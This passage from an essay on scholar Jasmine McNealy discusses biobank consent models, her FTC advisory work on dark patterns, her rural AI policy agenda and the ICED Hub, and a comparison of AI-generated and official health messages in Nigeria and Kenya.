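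Barnes and colleagues propose "demonstrated consent", which may be the strongest defence of individual consent because it addresses several of McNealy's objections. A donor first gives broad consent, with any restrictions they want. The biobank then creates a digital token for the sample on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and adds an entry whenever a study uses the sample. Software checks each new request against the donor's choices. Donors can ask an AI language model to explain the studies, and they can withdraw consent or ignore the system altogether.

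This could avoid the transparency paradox, because the full details remain available and each donor can ask for as much explanation as they want. Donors also learn about studies that nobody had planned when they gave their samples. But a donor who never looks at the record will know no more than under ordinary broad consent. Barnes and colleagues say that consent systems should consider the common good, yet relatives still have no say, because the donor alone controls the settings for DNA that the whole family shares.

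Beck, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Selling Ethics*, thought demonstrated consent was just dynamic consent with new technology. They pointed out that the proposal's first author was the founder and chief executive of a blockchain company. This is a good reason to check the technical claims, but it does not make the argument wrong.

McNealy and Megan Doerr, a researcher at the non-profit Sage Bionetworks, responded in "Challenges to Demonstrated Consent in Biobanking" (2025), a short commentary in *The American Journal of Bioethics*. It covers security and privacy, individuals and groups, the limits of language, the difference between transparency and trust, and regulation. Better software might deal with some of the security and language problems, but it would not help with groups, because the system records only the donor's wishes. Transparency also does not guarantee trust, since a donor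 may see exactly what a biobank is doing and dislike it.

### Who can consent for a community

A year earlier, in *Community Consent*, McNealy and Doerr (2024) had argued that researchers who use this kind of networked data need the community's consent in addition to each participant's. Asking the community spreads information about a study, can reduce resistance to it, and helps researchers find suitable ways to recruit people.

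Community consent works best when the community has a government. Several Native American tribes, for example, have leaders who can decide whether researchers may use members' biological data. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health faced criticism because its All of Us research programme had recruited Native Americans in cities without consulting tribes. Some Native Americans in those cities might still have wanted to take part, perhaps because they were not formal members of a tribe or disagreed with its leaders. McNealy and Doerr recognise this conflict but offer no rule for resolving it.

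Many communities have no government. People with the same rare disease, for example, may live in different countries and never meet. In such cases, McNealy and Doerr want researchers to look for whoever can best represent the group and to acknowledge in print that nobody can fully do so. That acknowledgment is honest, but the approach gives researchers a lot of influence over who speaks for the people they want to study.

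Community consent therefore solves only part of the problem. A tribe can negotiate conditions and object to harms that affect all its members, which a single donor can't do, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the community and who may speak for it. Community consent helps even less with a site like GEDmatch, because a family's distant cousins may belong to many communities and have no common representative.

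For relatives, legally limiting how others may use the data is probably more practical, and it fits McNealy's call to prohibit some uses. In January 2020 a Utah lawmaker wanted to stop police from using consumer genealogy databases to find criminals, according to a news item listed by the Berkman Klein Center. Such a ban would protect people whose relatives had uploaded DNA, without anyone having to find them and ask permission. It would also have prevented the search that led police to the Golden State Killer suspect.

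## Government advice and AI policy for rural communities

McNealy spent a year as a technology policy advisor to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and is the closest thing the United States has to a national privacy regulator. The best evidence for when she served is an undated notice from the UF Center for Public Interest Communications, part of her college. In it, the center welcomed her as interim director of research for "this spring and summer" and described the FTC appointment as "now concluding".

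The notice lists her as an associate professor in her present department. The FTC still listed her in Telecommunication in April 2021, and she was a full professor by August 2024, so that spring was probably in 2022, 2023 or 2024. The two earlier years are more likely because a post ending in 2024 would have overlapped with her fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. The notice does not describe her duties at the agency.

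### The dark patterns workshop

Before the appointment, McNealy took part as an outside expert in an online FTC workshop on April 29, 2021. The workshop was about dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some websites slip extra items into a customer's shopping cart or make people click through a maze of screens to avoid a charge, according to Women Talk Design's *Federal Trade Commission Workshop on Anti-Patterns in Design*. The FTC's *Dark Patterns Workshop Agenda* lists McNealy on a panel about communities of colour, alongside Stephanie Nguyen, then a research scientist and fellow at the Rita Allen Foundation.

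McNealy and Nguyen wrote up the discussion as "The Impact of Dark Patterns on Communities of Color", which Data & Society published on its blog in May 2021. The panel started from the premise that these communities have long been disadvantaged as consumers and that the same biases have carried over online. According to LexBlog, speakers at the workshop warned that companies use zip codes to target communities of colour and that others then buy these communities' private information. Because many American neighbourhoods are still segregated, a company can use zip codes to single out Black customers without recording anyone's race.

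Nguyen joined the FTC that October as acting chief technology officer and later got the job permanently, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Khan Appoints New Chief Technology Officer & Public Affairs Director*. Her post was separate from McNealy's.

McNealy has also advised her own university, as a member of the task force that produced the University of Florida's *UF AI BlueSky Task Force Full Report* (2025). On April 1, 2026, she spoke for the university's AI Ethics and Policy Workgroup at a conference in Orlando on AI in higher education, according to the University of Florida's *Conference Agenda*.

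### A policy agenda for rural AI

In 2023 McNealy was a visiting fellow at the Shorenstein Center, a research center on media and politics at Harvard's Kennedy School. She planned to research useful ways for governments to deal with technology, particularly algorithmic systems, according to the center. The same year she became a senior fellow in technology policy at the Mozilla Foundation, a post she held into 2024.

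Her Mozilla project was about "rural AI", her term for how AI systems are built for, used in and experienced by rural communities. She wanted to develop a theory of how these systems arise in rural places and what they do there, starting with the rural Southeast, then Appalachia, the Midwest and other regions. She also planned to compare residents' views of AI with policymakers' views and to write policy frameworks that would promote equity and reduce bias. The project paid particular attention to groups such as Black, Indigenous, migrant, farming and low-income residents.

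McNealy (2023) argued for a policy agenda on AI in rural communities in *We Need A Policy Agenda for Rural AI*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. She acknowledged that "rural" has no universal definition and used it for places outside population centres and their suburbs. These places cover about 86% of American land and have nearly 60 million residents, just under a fifth of Americans. About 14 million of these residents are Black, Latino, Asian or Native American.

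Many rural residents can't use AI services because they lack a good internet connection. Four percent of rural hospitals closed between 2013 and 2020, and their patients had to travel about 20 miles farther for inpatient care. Telehealth, in which patients talk to a doctor by phone or video, is a popular substitute, and many telehealth services now use machine learning. But nearly 17% of rural residents lacked reliable broadband in 2019, so patients whose hospital has closed may be unable to use telehealth either. Congress provided $65 billion for broadband and related programmes in 2021, but McNealy warned that places without data on their own coverage could miss out on the money.

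Rural communities that already have AI face other problems. Precision agriculture depends on constant data collection to raise productivity and diagnose plant diseases. McNealy pointed out that this data can reveal things about individuals and communities as well as crops. For instance, someone who knows a farm's yields can infer a lot about its owner's income. Most of the systems are proprietary, so the manufacturer's terms of service, which farmers have little power to change, determine who owns the data and how well it is protected.

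McNealy also objected to surveillance by public authorities. Rural police were acquiring drones and facial recognition software, and some rural housing authorities were using facial recognition to watch people in public housing. She called these tools error-prone and said people in cities and suburbs deserved protection from them too.

McNealy's main legal demand was a federal data protection law covering all industries. She also wanted rural people to help write AI policy. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had recommended consulting diverse communities, including rural ones, but it was not binding. The Biden administration's Rural Partners Network worked on jobs, infrastructure and economic sustainability in only 11 states and territories. McNealy wanted the government to address rural technology, including AI, and to hear from people in many more places.

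The article is better at explaining why rural communities need an AI agenda than at setting one out. McNealy did not say who should speak for rural communities or what should happen when they disagree. Her proposals on community consent had the same weak point. For example, a county may want a data centre for the tax revenue while farmers near the site worry about their water.

She organised a workshop on the subject at the University of Florida on October 24–25, 2023, about a week after the article appeared. It covered connectivity, discrimination by algorithms, and links between AI and natural resources, according to Hendrix (2024), in *What We're Talking About When We Talk About Rural AI*. Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, attended and interviewed McNealy and three other participants for a podcast in May 2024. One of them was Theodora Dryer, who directs the Water Justice and Technology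 Studio. McNealy returned to the subject in "Rural Inclusion in AI Policy", a 2025 chapter in Oxford University Press's *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*.

### Whether rural areas need their own rules

A separate policy for rural areas makes sense only if AI affects them differently. In *Rural Digital Footprints*, a talk at a Wisconsin conference on rural economies, Thebault-Spieker (2024) connected AI to gaps in digital information about rural places. A model trained on online text will probably contain less information about a small town than about Chicago, because fewer people have written about the town.

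The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing in Kansas* uses the term "rural invisibility" for a similar problem in health care. Rural communities are underrepresented in the data behind AI health systems and in the design, testing and governance of those systems. Rural clinics may have more trouble identifying a bad system. They have limited access to lawyers, research ethics boards and data governance, according to the National Rural Health Association's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Paper*, and their staff often do several jobs.

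*Gaps in Artificial Intelligence Research for Rural Health in the United States* reviews studies that developed, used or evaluated AI tools in rural American health care. A search of three databases for work published between January 2010 and April 2025 found only 26 such studies. Researchers have neglected the subject, and there is too little direct evidence to be confident about whether AI works as well in rural hospitals as it does elsewhere.

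There is also a good case for general rules. Facial recognition can misidentify a public housing tenant in a city as easily as one in a small town, and farmers have much the same problem with terms of service as anyone who uses an app. McNealy's main proposal, a federal data protection law, would apply everywhere. Rules for rural areas also need a boundary, and any boundary will put some neighbours under different rules. If the problem is slow internet, a government can direct money to the homes that have it, wherever they are.

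Rural places also differ widely. In 2025 the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that funds work on technology and society, brought together grantees and experts on rural communities, including McNealy. They warned against one-size-fits-all technology projects, according to the endowment's *Shaping AI on Rural Terms*. One participant said that some people now wanted Starlink, the satellite internet service, while others would never consider it because of the public figures associated with it. A single AI policy for all rural communities could easily fail to account for such differences.

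General rules can still fail in rural areas because they assume resources that rural institutions may not have. Suppose a law requires every hospital to test an AI diagnostic tool on its own patients before using it. A large city hospital could do this in a few weeks. A rural hospital with 20 beds might need years to see enough cases, and might have nobody qualified to analyse them. It would have to break the law or go without the tool.

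It is probably best to write general rules and check how they would work in rural areas before adopting them, which is the idea behind the Federation of American Scientists' "rural-proofing". In the hospital example, lawmakers could let several small hospitals pool their results. Privacy rights should rarely need a rural version. Separate rural spending, especially on infrastructure, is easier to justify than separate rights. McNealy made a similar point at the Siegel meeting when she asked whether communities that want technology "have the infrastructure to sustain it".

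### The ICED Hub

McNealy founded ICED Labs in February 2024, and by August 29 it had become the ICED Hub, with her as director, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Named Director of UFCJC Infrastructure for Communities, Ecology for Data* (2024). Building on her ecological approach to data governance, the hub studies the infrastructure and "ecology" around technologies, including how they fail and whom they affect. It started with five students from communication, engineering and law. Her duties include raising outside funding and speaking to the media.

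The hub began with three projects. Rural x AI continues her work on rural communities. Infrastructure for Influencing looks at how social media users try to get around algorithms that regulate what they post, for example by misspelling a word. Critical Conversations examines what helps students succeed in engineering doctoral programmes, and is less related to data governance than the other two.

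The hub's public output in 2025 and 2026 seems to have been mostly events and talks. It hosts the Rural x AI + Policy Workshop, according to the Berkman Klein Center, and McNealy appeared as the hub's director on a data privacy podcast in March 2025 and at the Orlando conference in 2026. Her University of Florida directory entry lists the rural chapter and the commentary on biobank consent for 2025 and nothing for 2026. The entry does not link either publication to the hub, so it is hard to separate the group's research from McNealy's own.

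### Health messages in Nigeria and Kenya

McNealy's other main AI study of 2025 was about public health in Africa. She wrote it with Yewande Addie, a media and communications scholar, for the same Oxford collection as the rural chapter. It was out by late July, when the Berkman Klein Center announced it in *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South* (2025). "Epistemic justice" here concerns whose knowledge counts. For example, a campaign about childbirth might draw only on doctors' knowledge, or also on that of local midwives and mothers.

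In *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, Addie and McNealy compared 120 messages about vaccine hesitancy and maternal health. Health ministries and local organisations produced 80 of them. The other 40 came from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H., a health chatbot that the World Health Organization launched in April 2024. The researchers analysed each message's storytelling and whether it included local knowledge, women's perspectives and local ways of telling stories.

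Neither group of messages did well on both accuracy and cultural fit. The official campaigns were more accurate but relied heavily on medical authority and made little use of community knowledge. The AI messages contained more cultural references, according to *Vaccines and motherhood*, an account of the study published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, but many were shallow or wrong. One message meant to calm young Kenyans' fears that vaccines harm fertility used the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" Some messages used farming metaphors that might suit rural readers but put off people in cities.

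Of the two AI systems, S.A.R.A.H. was medically precise but formulaic, and it sometimes gave incomplete answers or needed a reset. ChatGPT's messages were livelier but not always culturally appropriate. Some AI-generated images had distorted faces. Nearly all the messages, whether from people or AI, treated the public as passive recipients of expert advice.

The study was small, with only five AI messages for each combination of system, country and topic if the 40 were divided evenly. Results also depend on the prompt, since a user who asks for a message aimed at mothers in Lagos will get something different from one who asks about Nigeria in general. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, so the findings about language errors and distorted faces may already be out of date. The finding about passive audiences should last longer because it applied to the official campaigns too.

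The researchers judged the messages themselves and did not test them on Nigerians or Kenyans, so the study can't show which messages people understood or believed, or whether any of them led to more vaccinations. A slogan that a scholar finds embarrassing might work on a teenager, and a culturally rich message might persuade nobody. A good next step would be a trial that showed different versions to expectant mothers and then asked what they remembered and planned to do.

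In *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, Addie and McNealy (2025) argued that African governments should require community consultation before anyone deploys an AI health tool, and should assess whether the tool suits the local culture as well as whether it works. They also wanted health data to stay in the country, and proposed that the African Union set standards it could enforce. Nigeria's 2024 AI strategy already called for cultural sensitivity, but they thought it had few ways to ensure this.

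The study supports consultation better than the other recommendations. Local reviewers could have caught a misused metaphor before it reached the public. Keeping health data in the country might protect patients or give governments more bargaining power, but a comparison of 120 messages does not show where to store it. Greater national control would not necessarily give communities more of a voice, since health ministries had helped produce the official campaigns that left out community knowledge.
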